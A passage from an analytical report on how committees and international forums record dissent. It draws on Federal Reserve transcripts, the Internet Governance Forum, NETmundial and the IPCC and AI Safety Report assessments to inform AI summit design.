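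In the model, the gap arises because governors can meet without a transcript more easily than presidents can. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described such meetings in a memoir that Swank and colleagues quote. At first Greenspan visited the governors individually to make sure of their votes. Later he used the board's own Monday meeting, held the day before the committee met and without the regional presidents. Meyer found Monday's discussion "a much truer give-and-take" than the next day's prepared presentations.

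Meyer's account shows that pre-meetings took place after 1993, but he joined in 1996 and could not say whether there had been fewer before 1993. Members also had reasons to hide disagreement long before the transcripts. Frederick Schultz, an earlier vice-chairman, said, "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public."

Swank and colleagues found that decisions became harder in the later period, so easier decisions do not explain the fall in dissent. The committee changed its rate ten times in that period, compared with five times in the earlier one. Seven of the ten changes were increases, some of them unwelcome to the Clinton administration. The rate also differed more often from the one given by standard formulas.

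Greenspan's growing authority is a more serious rival explanation. The board of governors also votes on regulations, bank mergers and budgets, which the rate-setting committee's transcripts do not cover. The Minneapolis Star Tribune found that governors' dissents in those votes also fell, from an average of 21 a year in 1986–1993 to five a year in 1994–1997, and then to none for ten years. Publishing the transcripts can't directly explain that drop, so part of the governors' silence on interest rates was probably deference to Greenspan.

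Governors have lately begun to dissent again, although the five-year rule still applies. *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026) reports a lone dissent by Michelle Bowman in 2024, several by Stephen Miran from 2025, and one by Lisa Cook in October 2026, when she and the president of the Cleveland bank both wanted a higher rate. *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (Burns, 2026) reports that the current chairman, Kevin Warsh, had said he wanted a "good family fight". Three members voted against the decision at his second meeting. Dissent evidently depends on the chair's attitude and the politics of the day as well as on the transcript.

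### Better preparation and less spontaneity

Hansen and colleagues object that earlier studies looked only for conformity and missed the possible benefit that people prepare better when they know others will read their words. To separate the two effects, they compared newcomers with experienced members before and after 1993. Outsiders know least about newcomers, so newcomers have the most to gain or lose from what they say. The comparison cancels out anything that affected the whole committee at the same time, such as the state of the economy.

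A computer program sorted the words of each speech into topics and measured how much of the speech each topic took up. Across the committee, meetings became more scripted and less interactive after 1993. In the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, newcomers came to use more figures and cover a wider range of topics than experienced members did. In the discussion of policy, where members have to react to one another, newcomers interjected less, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language.

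To compare the gain with the loss, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's topics recurred in other members' later remarks, using a method similar to the one Google used to rank web pages. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially on Greenspan. They conclude that the benefit from preparation was at least as strong as the harm from conformity. But influence over topics is only a rough sign of better decisions, because a newcomer can get others to discuss a subject by reading out well-researched figures and still be unwilling to say that the chairman is wrong.

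Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, examined 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chair in 29% of cases. Publicity lowered that by about 10 percentage points, while presidents' disagreement fell by about 4 points. Iaryczower and colleagues then built a model of the committee to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. They found that publicity improved recommendations overall, though it made them worse in booms and better in recessions. The main reason was that members who usually leaned towards higher or lower rates suppressed that tendency to look competent and impartial.

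This favours public meetings for technical questions, but it depends on treating each member's leaning as a bias and on each state of the economy having a right answer. In a dispute over how much risk the benefits of AI justify, the participants' leanings are the disagreement, so a public meeting that led them to suppress those leanings would hide what the organisers wanted to hear.

### What members say and how they vote

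Even when members disagreed aloud, they often voted with the chairman. Meade's corrected figures in *The FOMC* (2005) show that 11.8% of voting members at the meetings from 1989 to 1997 voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposed rate, while only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Reserve Bank presidents without a vote that year voiced disagreement in 19.3% of cases. People apparently speak more freely when they don't have to vote.

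Meade suggests several reasons why members vote for a decision they argued against. The difference may be too small to be worth a formal dissent. Members may think that many dissents would weaken the institution, or want to support the chairman, who has to defend the decision before Congress. They may also speak mainly to influence the next decision. *Is There a Limit on FOMC Dissents?* finds that whether members dissented under Greenspan also depended on the alphabetical order of voting and on how many colleagues had already dissented. The paper treats this as an unspoken limit on dissent. A chair could remove that effect by collecting the votes simultaneously in writing.

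Tsang and Yang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, measure the disagreement that votes leave out, which they call hidden dissent. They labelled what each voting member said at 370 meetings between 1976 and 2018 with that member's vote. This gave 3,950 cases, of which just under 7% were votes against. Tsang and Yang used a language program to turn every sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then trained a second program to compare a member's sentences with the chair's and predict from the differences whether the member had voted no.

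The program gives each member a score from 0, for strong support, to 1, for substantial opposition. A member who voted yes but has a high score talked much like people who voted no. At the meeting of May 1998, for example, Cathy Minehan of the Boston bank argued for tighter policy because of inflation and then voted to leave the interest rate unchanged. Tsang and Yang find that hidden dissent is common and rises when inflation goes up or unemployment goes down. Stock and bond markets also react to the hidden dissent in the committee's minutes.

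The score measures only dissent voiced in the meeting, so governors who settled their differences beforehand would score low however far apart they had been. The program also learned from people willing to vote no, and those who never do so may express doubt differently. Most diplomatic meetings hold no votes, so scoring the transcript of a UN session in the same way would require some other record of who really objected, such as written explanations of position.

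### Delegates with an audience at home

Members of the committee mostly want to look competent, whereas ministers want to look loyal to the people who sent them. Swank and colleagues describe another model, by Stasavage, in which representatives worry about seeming biased against their own side, so in public they posture by proposing whatever their side most wants. Publicity may therefore lead experts to understate their disagreement and delegates to exaggerate theirs.

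There is some evidence of this at the Federal Reserve too, because regional presidents partly represent their districts. Iaryczower and colleagues found that presidents' recommendations clearly followed local unemployment only after they knew that the transcripts would become public. They estimate that a typical president would recommend a rate 0.14 percentage points above the committee's when district unemployment was three points below the national average, and 0.14 points below the committee's when it was about three points above. The presidents may have been passing on useful local knowledge or playing to a local audience. Iaryczower and colleagues also estimate that, under publicity, larger differences between regions led to less conformity but more policy errors.

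Citing a study by Stasavage, Swank and colleagues report that ministers in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate European laws, tended to present a united front despite internal divisions, and that the Council used subsidiary committees to keep disagreements from becoming public. The study also contains a warning that opening European institutions would lead to backroom discussions and deals over lunch. Swank and colleagues see the same habit in the Netherlands, where parliament debates in public but parties settle many decisions beforehand. Politicians promise before each election to end the practice, then resume it once in government.

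Cameras at an AI summit may encourage officials to agree on a text before the session and ministers to use the session for speeches to voters. Closing the session helps with both problems only if participants trust one another not to leak.

### Votes, reasons and names

A meeting can publish the votes or final positions, the reasons people gave, and who gave which reason. The Federal Reserve publishes all three, at different times. Its statement on the day of the decision names anyone who voted against it and gives the rate they preferred. The minutes appear three weeks later and report the arguments without naming who made them. The transcript is published after five years and includes the names.

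Before 1993, votes were already public and governors dissented fairly often. The change was the release of a verbatim record of who had said what. It seems to have affected behaviour even with a five-year delay, long enough for many members to have left. Hansen and colleagues think the delay rules out any effect through financial markets, so the likely cause is members' concern for their professional reputations. An organiser who promises to release a transcript after some years should therefore not expect people to talk as if there were none.

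The Chatham House Rule lets participants publish the reasons given in a meeting without revealing the names or affiliations of anyone who attended, including those who never spoke.

In the model, leaving out the names should spread the doubt over all three experts. If outsiders learn that the experts split two to one but not who stood alone, each expert's rating is the average of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.17. The table gives the ratings for *p* = 0.5.

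| What outsiders see | Each expert, if all agree | Majority in a split | Lone dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each expert's view, with names | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| The three views, without names | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Only the decision, where two favourable views justify a change | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Anonymity more than doubles the dissenter's rating but lowers the majority's, so the group still looks better if it agrees. Two experts who disagree still gain from a pre-meeting, which raises their expected rating from 0.39 to 0.52. This gain is about half what it would be if the record included names. Anonymity should therefore weaken the pressure for a united front without removing it.

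The rule also depends on participants keeping their word, and it protects them only from outsiders. A minister in the room still hears what a junior official says, and a delegate's colleague can still report it home. Like a confidential questionnaire, the rule gives little cover in a group as small as the institute network.

Governments that take a public position have less need for privacy than individual experts do. When a country refuses to sign a declaration, the decision belongs to the government, so the delegate who announces it loses no personal standing as an expert. Readers can already see which countries refused to sign AI summit declarations. Each government could also publish a short written statement of its reasons, approved beforehand by its capital, with little risk to the delegate.

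Technical discussions need the opposite arrangement, a prompt account of the arguments on each side and how many participants found them convincing, with no names attached. By contrast, *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency* (Koroes, 2026) reports that Robert Hetzel, formerly of the Richmond Fed, wants the committee to publish its transcripts sooner to make members more accountable. A shorter delay would probably strengthen both effects of the 1993 decision, giving members more reason to prepare and more reason to settle their differences before the recorded meeting.

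## Evaluations of the Internet Governance Forum and the World Summit on the Information Society

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which the UN has convened every year since 2006, makes no decisions, unlike the Federal Reserve's committee, which must reach one at every meeting. The forum's supporters believe that people speak more frankly when no text is at stake. Two decades of meetings should be enough to test that belief, but most of the forum's evaluators also took part in it, and few looked at dissent directly. The negotiations around the forum, which ended in agreed texts in 2005 and 2025, offer a rough comparison.

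### Who controls the internet's core resources

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a UN summit held in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. It dealt with the spread of information technology, especially to poorer countries, but the hardest dispute was over the internet's core resources. The most sensitive of these was the root zone file, the master list used to find the servers for each top-level domain, such as .com or .ke. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, managed the domain name system, and the US Department of Commerce had to authorise changes to the root zone file. Other governments could only advise ICANN, through a committee.

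Many governments objected to one country holding this power over a network that everyone used. The United States and much of the technical community feared that control by a group of governments would bring political interference. Leaders in Geneva acknowledged that their views differed and asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group to prepare the negotiations for Tunis.

### Four models in place of one recommendation

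The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society, who served in their personal capacity and on an equal footing. The UN's scientific panel on AI also has 40 members, who serve on the same terms.

According to its *Background Report* (2005), the Working Group on Internet Governance saw its role as preparing for negotiations, not conducting them. It began by gathering facts. Small teams wrote 21 draft papers, which the group posted online for comment, and another 16 papers followed on how well existing arrangements worked. In all, 105 contributors sent 182 written comments. The group then produced a short report that the members agreed on and the longer *Background Report*, which indicates whether the whole group or only some members shared an opinion.

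Members agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role in international internet governance, which amounted to rejecting the American position in principle. They also agreed to recommend a new forum for dialogue, but could not agree on who should oversee the core resources. According to a press release from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, this is why the report contains four models.

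| Model | Oversight of the core resources | Role of companies and civil society |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Global Internet Council of governments, anchored in the UN, takes over the US Commerce Department's functions, and ICANN answers to it | Advisers |
| 2 | No new oversight body, but perhaps a stronger governmental advisory committee at ICANN | Full and equal participants in the new forum |
| 3 | An International Internet Council, led by governments, handles policy issues that involve national interests | Advisers |
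| 4 | A government-led Global Internet Policy Council appoints a committee to oversee a reformed ICANN, which the private sector leads | Observers on the council, equal participants in a separate forum |

All the members supported presenting several models, though not every member supported each one. This is the kind of meta-consensus that Dryzek and Niemeyer describe, in which people agree on what the options are but prefer different ones. Readers could see that the main choice was whether governments should have their own council and, if so, whether ICANN should answer to it. The law firm Pinsent Masons was less impressed and headlined its news report *Internet governance four ideas no consensus*.

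The report's account of the four models is incomplete as a record of disagreement. It omits how many members favoured each model and gives almost no arguments for or against them, so a delegate in Tunis could not learn from it what evidence might change anyone's mind.

The other weakness was that the United States had stayed out. The news service IP-Watch reported that it did so to avoid having to agree to the final report. Shortly before the group published its report, the US government announced that it had no intention of giving up control of the root zone file, according to CircleID's *Working Group on Internet Governance Releases Report*. The group had promised its members that they could disagree, but that was not enough for a government that expected to be outnumbered. Letting governments submit their own model without endorsing the rest of the report might have helped.

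In the Tunis Agenda, the text from its second meeting, the World Summit on the Information Society merely took note of the group's report. Governments copied the group's definition of internet governance almost word for word and asked the Secretary-General to convene the forum, but they adopted none of the four models. Instead, they declared that all governments should have "an equal role and responsibility" and called for "enhanced cooperation" among them, without specifying whether that required a new body.

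The United States and ICANN kept control of the domain name system for the time being, according to CircleID's *From Tunis New Internet Governance Forum*. Willie Currie of the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, thought the outcome reflected the balance of power between countries, since the United States saw oversight of the internet as a strategic interest.

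The summit adopted what the working group had agreed on and postponed the rest. A later UN working group on enhanced cooperation ended in 2018 without agreeing on recommendations. The Commerce Department gave up its role in October 2016, when its contract with ICANN expired, and no council of governments replaced it, an outcome closest to the second model. Publishing four options gave readers in 2005 a better idea of where the dispute might end than a compromise text would have, though it did not resolve the dispute.

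### A forum without decisions

The working group wanted a forum where anyone could raise any internet governance issue. Under the Tunis Agenda, the IGF is to discuss policy, connect bodies whose work overlaps, help developing countries take part, identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". But it has no oversight function, its process is non-binding, and governments gave it no procedure for agreeing on recommendations.

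The IGF held 18 annual meetings between 2006 and 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Charting the Course*. APC (2026) reports that the next meeting will be in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, and that the organisers expect more than 9,000 participants from over 165 countries.

A small secretariat in Geneva prepares the meetings with a Multi-stakeholder Advisory Group, whose members the Secretary-General selects from governments, business, civil society and the technical community. Anyone may propose a workshop, and the advisory group chooses among the proposals and plans the main sessions. Afterward, the forum publishes transcripts of the sessions, reports on the workshops and a chair's summary, whose wording nobody has to accept.

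The IGF's work continues between its annual meetings, and Digital Watch's *IGF established* lists coordinating this work among the secretariat's tasks. Dynamic coalitions are open groups that each follow a single subject. Best practice forums collect experience of what has worked, and policy networks study broader questions. More than 170 national, regional and youth forums have also formed.

*IGF Delegation Readings* (2021), a briefing for people attending the forum, defends this design on the ground that participants can take up an issue "without concern that a decision may be taken against ...". If this is right, the forum should bring out doubts that negotiators conceal to protect their bargaining position. It should also help officials whose governments would otherwise have to clear every statement in advance. We have less reason to expect it to help people who fear for their reputations,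 since the sessions are open and the transcripts public. The Federal Reserve's governors became more guarded when they knew that transcripts would be published after five years, and the IGF publishes its transcripts sooner than that.

### Evaluators with a stake in the forum

The General Assembly renewed the IGF's mandate in 2010, and the UN set up a working group on how to improve the forum. Its members were 22 governments, including countries that had hosted the forum. Another 20 people from business, civil society, the technical and academic community and intergovernmental organisations were invited to participate. The group drew on its members' experience, open consultations and a questionnaire that received 23 replies. It consulted people who knew the forum but did not study what happened in its sessions.

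After the group's first two meetings, its chair reported a "significant divergence of views among member States" on several proposals, and the group could not finalise its recommendations, according to the United Nations (2011). It needed three more meetings and a new chair to finish. Its final recommendations, in the United Nations' *Report of the Working Group on Improvements to the Internet Governance Forum* (2012), include many that few could object to, such as a better website, more voluntary funding and clearer timetables.

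In a more ambitious recommendation, the group asked organisers to prepare each meeting around a set of policy questions and then publish messages that "map out converging and diverging opinions" on them. It also wanted the outcomes to reflect the full range of opinion in the IGF community. Presumably the group thought the existing summaries did not do this. To get a usable record of disagreement from an open discussion, someone has to set the questions beforehand and sort the answers afterward.

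In *How should the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) be improved?*, Christoph Steck, a Telefónica executive who represented business in the group, welcomed the report as evidence that processes involving all these groups "do work well". He may be right, but he had helped to write the report.

While the forum's mandate could expire, its supporters had a reason to defend the forum whenever they evaluated it. Musiani (2013), in *WSIS+10*, described the ten-year review of the summit as a "self-praising feast". The General Assembly renewed the forum's mandate again in 2015, for ten years. The UN made the forum permanent in December 2025, and in April 2026 it held a small, invitation-only expert meeting on what to change. Knodel (2026), who attended, wrote in *Shaping What Comes Next* that the forum's supporters "can stop trying to prove that multistakeholder dialogue matters" and start showing what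 it can deliver.

Insiders still do much of the evaluating. In *Beyond permanence*, Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026) draw on discussions in the advisory group's own working group on strategy. They want the IGF to have closer links to the places where governments make decisions and to produce timelier results. According to their CircleID summary, *Shaping the Future of the IGF*, they also want to preserve its "non-negotiating character". These aims may conflict, because participants have more reason to fight over the wording of a forum's messages as those messages gain influence over decisions elsewhere.

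Scholars have been more sceptical. In his book *Multi-Stakeholder Governance and the Internet Governance Forum*, the lawyer and activist Jeremy Malcolm distinguishes consensus between stakeholder groups from deliberative consensus. The difference matters for dissent because a text supported by "business" and "civil society" may conceal disagreements within each group. Malcolm (2015) later warned, in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, that people also apply the term "multi-stakeholder" to processes that give participants little real influence.

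In *Multi-stakeholderism in Internet governance* (2016), the political scientist Jeanette Hofmann calls multi-stakeholderism a fiction, meaning a story that makes sense of a disorderly world. She also calls it performative, because people who believe in the story of inclusion work to make it come true, even if they never fully succeed. Unlike "performed consensus", the term doesn't imply pretence. In an earlier paper, *Dismantling and Assembling a Governance Regime*, she judged the IGF to be an integral but "somewhat fragile" part of internet regulation.

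Other researchers have studied such processes from the inside. *Multistakeholder governance processes as production sites* examines the talks on enhanced cooperation, and builds on work by Epstein and Flyverbom on what happens where these processes meet intergovernmental institutions. The DNS Research Federation's *Net Effects* looks for evidence of the IGF's effects. Verhulst (2016), in *The Practice and Craft of Multistakeholder Governance*, reviewed seven internet policy initiatives, including the IGF, and concluded that the field needed a diagnostic tool. A forum's influence on policy doesn't show whether people disagreed openly in it, because a frank meeting can change nothing and a useful idea can spread from a meeting where nobody disputed it.

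### The twenty-year review

In the review that made the IGF permanent, governments negotiated the text and everyone else was consulted. Afnic, the company that runs France's .fr domain, describes the process. The ambassadors of Kenya and Albania led the talks and published a first draft in August 2025. They put the third revision through a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a government objects before a deadline. Governments objected to several dozen paragraphs. A compromise version failed in the same way a few days before the end of the process, and the president of the General Assembly had to intervene. The Assembly adopted the text on 17 December without a vote.

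In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments made the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN forum with its own secretariat and staff. They also asked the forum to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". The UN estimated the cost to the department that hosts the secretariat at about $1.27 million, including six posts.

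In *The UN Swallows the IGF* (2025), the Internet Governance Project, a group of academics that had argued for ending WSIS, considered the change to the IGF the only notable thing in the document. The new dialogue could endanger the forum's main advantage. If governments start to draft conclusions there, their delegates will arrive with instructions about the wording.

The transcript of the adoption session, in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), shows how little the governments agreed on:

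- The United States said it had "serious reservations" about international organisations legitimising international governance of the internet. It opposed references to the UN's scientific panel on AI and dissociated itself from all language contrary to its positions.
- Saudi Arabia objected to three paragraphs that mentioned sexual violence or reproductive health, as being outside the summit's subject. It also rejected the term "community networks" because the ITU had no agreed definition of it.
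- India regretted that the text left out the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which richer countries take on more of the burden. It called the omission "a dangerous precedent" and complained that the process could have been more transparent.

Afnic, which had contributed to the talks, praised the same process for its openness. Its praise may have been for the consultations, while India's comments were about the final days.

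The outcome document fails the test for performed consensus on at least one point, its request that a UN working group set up an AI fellowship for officials. The American delegate told the Assembly that such a programme was more bureaucracy and would not spread the benefits of AI, while the Indian delegate thought it could be "a game-changer" for developing countries. The resolution shows none of this disagreement and has a single "we" calling for the fellowship.

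The text is also vague enough for opposing sides to welcome it. The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* called it a success for governance by all groups. The RCC, an association of communications authorities mostly from former Soviet countries, found in it support for "a multilateral approach", which usually means one led by governments. Both can cite passages in the document, which endorses the involvement of all groups "in accordance with their respective roles" and reaffirms enhanced cooperation, still without defining it.

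### Frank speech or like-minded panels

Some evidence supports the IGF's defenders. APC calls the forum one of the few places where people with different views can openly discuss internet shutdowns, censorship and the lack of corporate accountability. APC takes part regularly and holds its own sessions there, so it has an interest in the forum's reputation. But it also has plenty of experience of other meetings, which makes it a plausible judge of where activists can raise which subjects. Governments that shut down the internet would be unlikely to agree to put that subject at the centre of a negotiation. CircleID's *A Constitutional Moment for the IGF* also credits the forum with quickly adding new issues such as AI to its schedule.

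Critics complain that the IGF produces panels of like-minded speakers and no results. The complaint about panels is believable because people who propose a workshop usually also suggest its speakers, and it is easier to invite allies than opponents. The experiments in Colorado and Finland suggest that such panels can leave people more certain of what they already thought, particularly without a moderator and a balanced briefing.

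There is less direct evidence that speakers agreed with one another. The 2012 working group wanted workshops to be "more relevant and inclusive", and a participant whose comments the IGF published asked for a more streamlined programme in 2025 to avoid redundancies. These remarks show that some people found the programme repetitive, but not that the speakers agreed. Nobody seems to have counted how often they did.

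The second part of the complaint, about results, is true if a result means a decision, because the forum was designed not to make decisions. The forum's critics would have to show that it could have made them without losing subjects such as censorship, and its defenders would have to show that it gained frankness by not making them. The existing evaluations cannot show either, because nobody has held the same discussion both with and without a text to negotiate. The people who answer questionnaires about the IGF are also mostly those who still find it worth attending, so the sample leaves out people who gave up on it, perhaps because the panels bored them.

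The closest comparison is the 2025 WSIS negotiation, which counts against the simple claim that people disagree more openly when no text is being negotiated. Governments stated their disagreements there more precisely than the evaluations of the IGF record them, often naming the paragraph and giving a reason, because they had to decide what they could not accept in a text. However, these were official positions, stated when the text could no longer change. Companies and civil society groups had up to three minutes each to speak before the text was adopted without a vote. The same governments may have revealed more in IGF workshops about what they would settle for, but no evaluator has gone through the workshops to find out.

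It seems likely that negotiation makes governments say what they object to, while a forum that makes no decisions lets other people raise topics governments would rather not discuss. A summit meant to do both would need a separate stage for each, with the open discussion early enough to affect the negotiated text.

The IGF could test this more rigorously with few resources. Its transcripts are public, so researchers could code which sessions contained a disagreement stated with reasons, much as Tsang and Yang used the Federal Reserve's transcripts to find hidden dissent. The advisory group could also pick half of the accepted workshops at random and require each to include a speaker nominated by critics of the organisers. If those sessions contained no more substantive dissent than the others, that would suggest like-minded panels are not the problem.

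### NETmundial and rough consensus

NETmundial, which Brazil hosted in São Paulo in April 2014, tried to combine open participation with an agreed text. It followed Edward Snowden's disclosures that American intelligence had spied on President Dilma Rousseff, among many others. The organisers invited written contributions from anyone, then posted a draft online for comments. At the meeting, governments, companies, civil society, and the technical and academic community lined up at separate microphones and took turns. Committees with members from each group then revised the text while other participants watched.

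The meeting adopted its statement by "rough consensus". The term comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. A chair may declare rough consensus even if some people still object, as long as the group has considered and answered their objections. An objector can demand a reply but, unlike in ordinary diplomatic consensus, has no veto. Espinosa's ruling against Bolivia at Cancún also denied an objector a veto, but the parties there had not agreed to work that way, and the decision mattered more to them than a non-binding statement would have.

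The NETmundial statement lists points for further discussion, including net neutrality (whether networks must treat all traffic alike), legal jurisdiction, and what it means for governments and others to take part on an "equal footing". Readers can therefore see which issues participants had not agreed on. In the closing session, Russia and Cuba objected to the outcome, and India's delegate withheld a final position until after consultations at home. Many civil society groups were also disappointed, especially with the wording on mass surveillance.

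This records disagreement better than most declarations do, but the list names only the disputed subjects, not who was on which side or why, and the statement omits the governments' reservations. Rough consensus also gives the chair considerable power. In a technical group, members can often check whether an objection has been answered, for instance by testing the software. When Russia objects to a principle of governance, nobody can test whether the reply was good enough, so the chair may end up counting how many people still object.

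NETmundial was also unusual because its host badly wanted a result, its text was not binding and participants had only two days to finish it. One meeting cannot show whether rough consensus would keep working if governments with more at stake used it repeatedly. It does show that organisers can list open disputes in the same document as the agreed text and still have the document adopted.

A successor meeting, NETmundial+10, endorsed guidelines for collaboration and consensus-building among all groups in April 2024. In its 2025 outcome document, the General Assembly took note of the guidelines as a contribution to inclusive participation, balanced representation and openness, but this does not commit any government to using them. Civil society groups have been more enthusiastic. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants suggested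 that the Geneva AI summit borrow from the guidelines and from the IGF's work between meetings.

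## How scientific assessments record disagreement

Governments that negotiate about climate change or AI rely on scientific assessments, reports in which a group of experts sums up what researchers know. The experts seldom agree on everything, and a minister will probably read only the summary. Whether a minority view reaches that summary depends largely on who has final say over the text. Governments have final say at the UN's climate panel, and the chair has it for the International AI Safety Report. The 40 members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI have final say over their own reports, but their first report gave no rules for handling dissent.

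### Line-by-line approval at the climate panel

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Scientists write the chapters of its assessments, and outside experts and governments comment on the drafts. Government delegates then meet the lead authors to approve the Summary for Policymakers, line by line and by consensus. The delegates accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

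The authors can refuse any change that contradicts their chapters, so a government will find it hard to insert something false, but much easier to get something true removed. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who co-led the chapter on international cooperation, said that delegates in Berlin in April 2014 accepted his section of the summary only after cutting every passage that made any government uncomfortable, which was about three quarters of the text. The chapter kept the material, but a minister who read only the summary would not have seen it.

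The IPCC's rules allow for dissent. If governments can't reach consensus on a report, they must explain their differing views and can ask the panel to record them. But a government that can keep a sentence out of the summary has little reason to ask for a footnote recording its disagreement instead.

Approval makes it hard for governments to dispute in negotiations what their own delegates have accepted, a benefit the AI assessments lack. The first IPCC assessment helped to bring about the UN climate convention (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, *The limits of consensus*, 2007).

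### The ice sheets in the 2007 assessment

Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote the article mainly to criticise the IPCC. They argued that the emphasis on consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, whose numbers then stick in policymakers' minds, while more extreme possibilities are left out or look less serious than they are. Their main example was sea level.

Ice sheets raise the sea level when their surface melts and when their glaciers slide faster into the ocean. The computer models behind the IPCC's 2007 report covered the melting but not the faster sliding, which researchers had recently observed. The IPCC's authors could not agree on how much the sliding would add, so they left it out of their projected range, a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. They warned in the summary that such processes could increase the rise, but that there was "no consensus on their magnitude" (reproduced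 on the blog RealClimate, 2007).

The 2001 assessment's range had gone up to 88 cm. The two figures came from different methods, but a reader who compared them could conclude that the danger had decreased, although the experts had become less sure. In a Delphi survey, an outlying estimate at least widens the reported spread, despite the pressure to conform. The IPCC instead left the whole subject out of its figures because experts disagreed.

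Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later studied how the IPCC's earlier consensus on the West Antarctic ice sheet had broken down. According to the abstract in Curry's *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), this was due partly to new evidence and partly to how the IPCC had chosen the authors and how they worked together. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) blamed reticence, arguing that caution is usually a virtue in science but too much could lock in future disasters. IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* says that IPCC authors sometimes leave out hotly debated items to get their main points across.

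Other scientists replied in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), that Oppenheimer and colleagues had made several misleading statements, and objected to the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. They had a point, since the 2007 summary discussed faster ice flow and gave an illustration in which it added 10 to 20 cm to sea level rise. But the table of projections left out this contribution, and busy readers are more likely to remember a table than a caveat.

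### What the climate panel changed

In 2010, after a review by a body representing the world's science academies, the IPCC gave all its authors a common vocabulary for describing uncertainty. Until then, its three working groups had used different scales. Authors now rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. When they can estimate a probability, they express it in fixed terms.

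| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The 2010 guidance also warns authors that a group tends to converge on a view once somebody has stated it and become overconfident in it. It suggests that each author write down a private assessment before the discussion.

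A minister can learn from the scales how firm a finding is, but often not why it is weak. Suppose ten studies have tested whether AI models help novices build a weapon, and the results conflict. Only two studies have tested whether the models help experts, and they agree. Authors might reasonably give both findings medium confidence. If the summary shows only the confidence level, a minister can't see that researchers disagree about novices, while on experts they agree but have little evidence.

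The 2021 assessment handled the ice sheets better. For very high emissions, the summary gives a likely rise of 63 to 101 cm by 2100. "Likely" leaves up to one chance in three that the true figure lies outside the range, and people who build sea walls care most about that possibility. The authors therefore added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out, and labelled this low confidence. Governments approved the sentence, so an extreme possibility can survive line-by-line approval when there is a recognised label for it. However, the guidance reserves low-confidence findings for matters of major concern, so less alarming minority views may still be left out.

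### The chair's decision in the International AI Safety Report

After the Bletchley summit, Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher, said in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* that Bengio's planned report could play a role like the IPCC's if it came out faster. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The team can probably publish faster because no government has to approve the text.

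The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* sets out what happens when government-nominated advisers disagree. The chair and the secretariat, which the British government provides, first look for consensus. If they can't find it, the chair decides. Advisers who still disagree with the near-final version can have their views noted in footnotes or an appendix. The rule for disagreement among experts in general is stronger. The writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree and present the debate objectively, according to the summary of the rules in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

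At least one adviser has used the right to dissent. In the interim version, Ireland's adviser, Ciarán Seoighe, noted his concern that its language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever people did. His objection was published, but only in a separate note near the end.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a dispute among experts in its executive summary. According to the report, opinion varies greatly on the risk that people lose control of AI systems within the next several years: "some consider it implausible, some consider it likely to occur", and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the harm could be so severe. A minister who reads only that sentence learns the main positions, but not how many experts hold each one or what evidence would change their minds.

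Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat jobs in the same way in the summary of the 2026 edition, writing that some economists expect new jobs to make up for the losses while others expect lower employment and wages. On AI capabilities up to 2030, they write that "it is plausible that progress could slow or plateau", continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, but they don't say who expects which outcome. They drew on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to make their scenarios more specific.

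An assessment's choice of scope can hide a disagreement. The 2026 edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, while the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment. The 2026 writers narrowed the scope to complement broader assessments such as the UN panel's, which is a sensible division of labour. But one of the main disputes about AI is whether frontier risks deserve more attention than existing harms. The University of Oxford quotes its researcher Brent Mittelstadt, who objected after Bletchley that the focus on frontier AI ignored a decade of research on the risks of existing systems. A minister reading the 2026 summary would not learn of this dispute.

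Thirty countries nominated advisers for the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and 29 did for the 2026 edition. The missing country is the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies. Readers can't tell from the list of countries whether the American government disagreed with the content, objected to the whole exercise or simply didn't nominate anyone.

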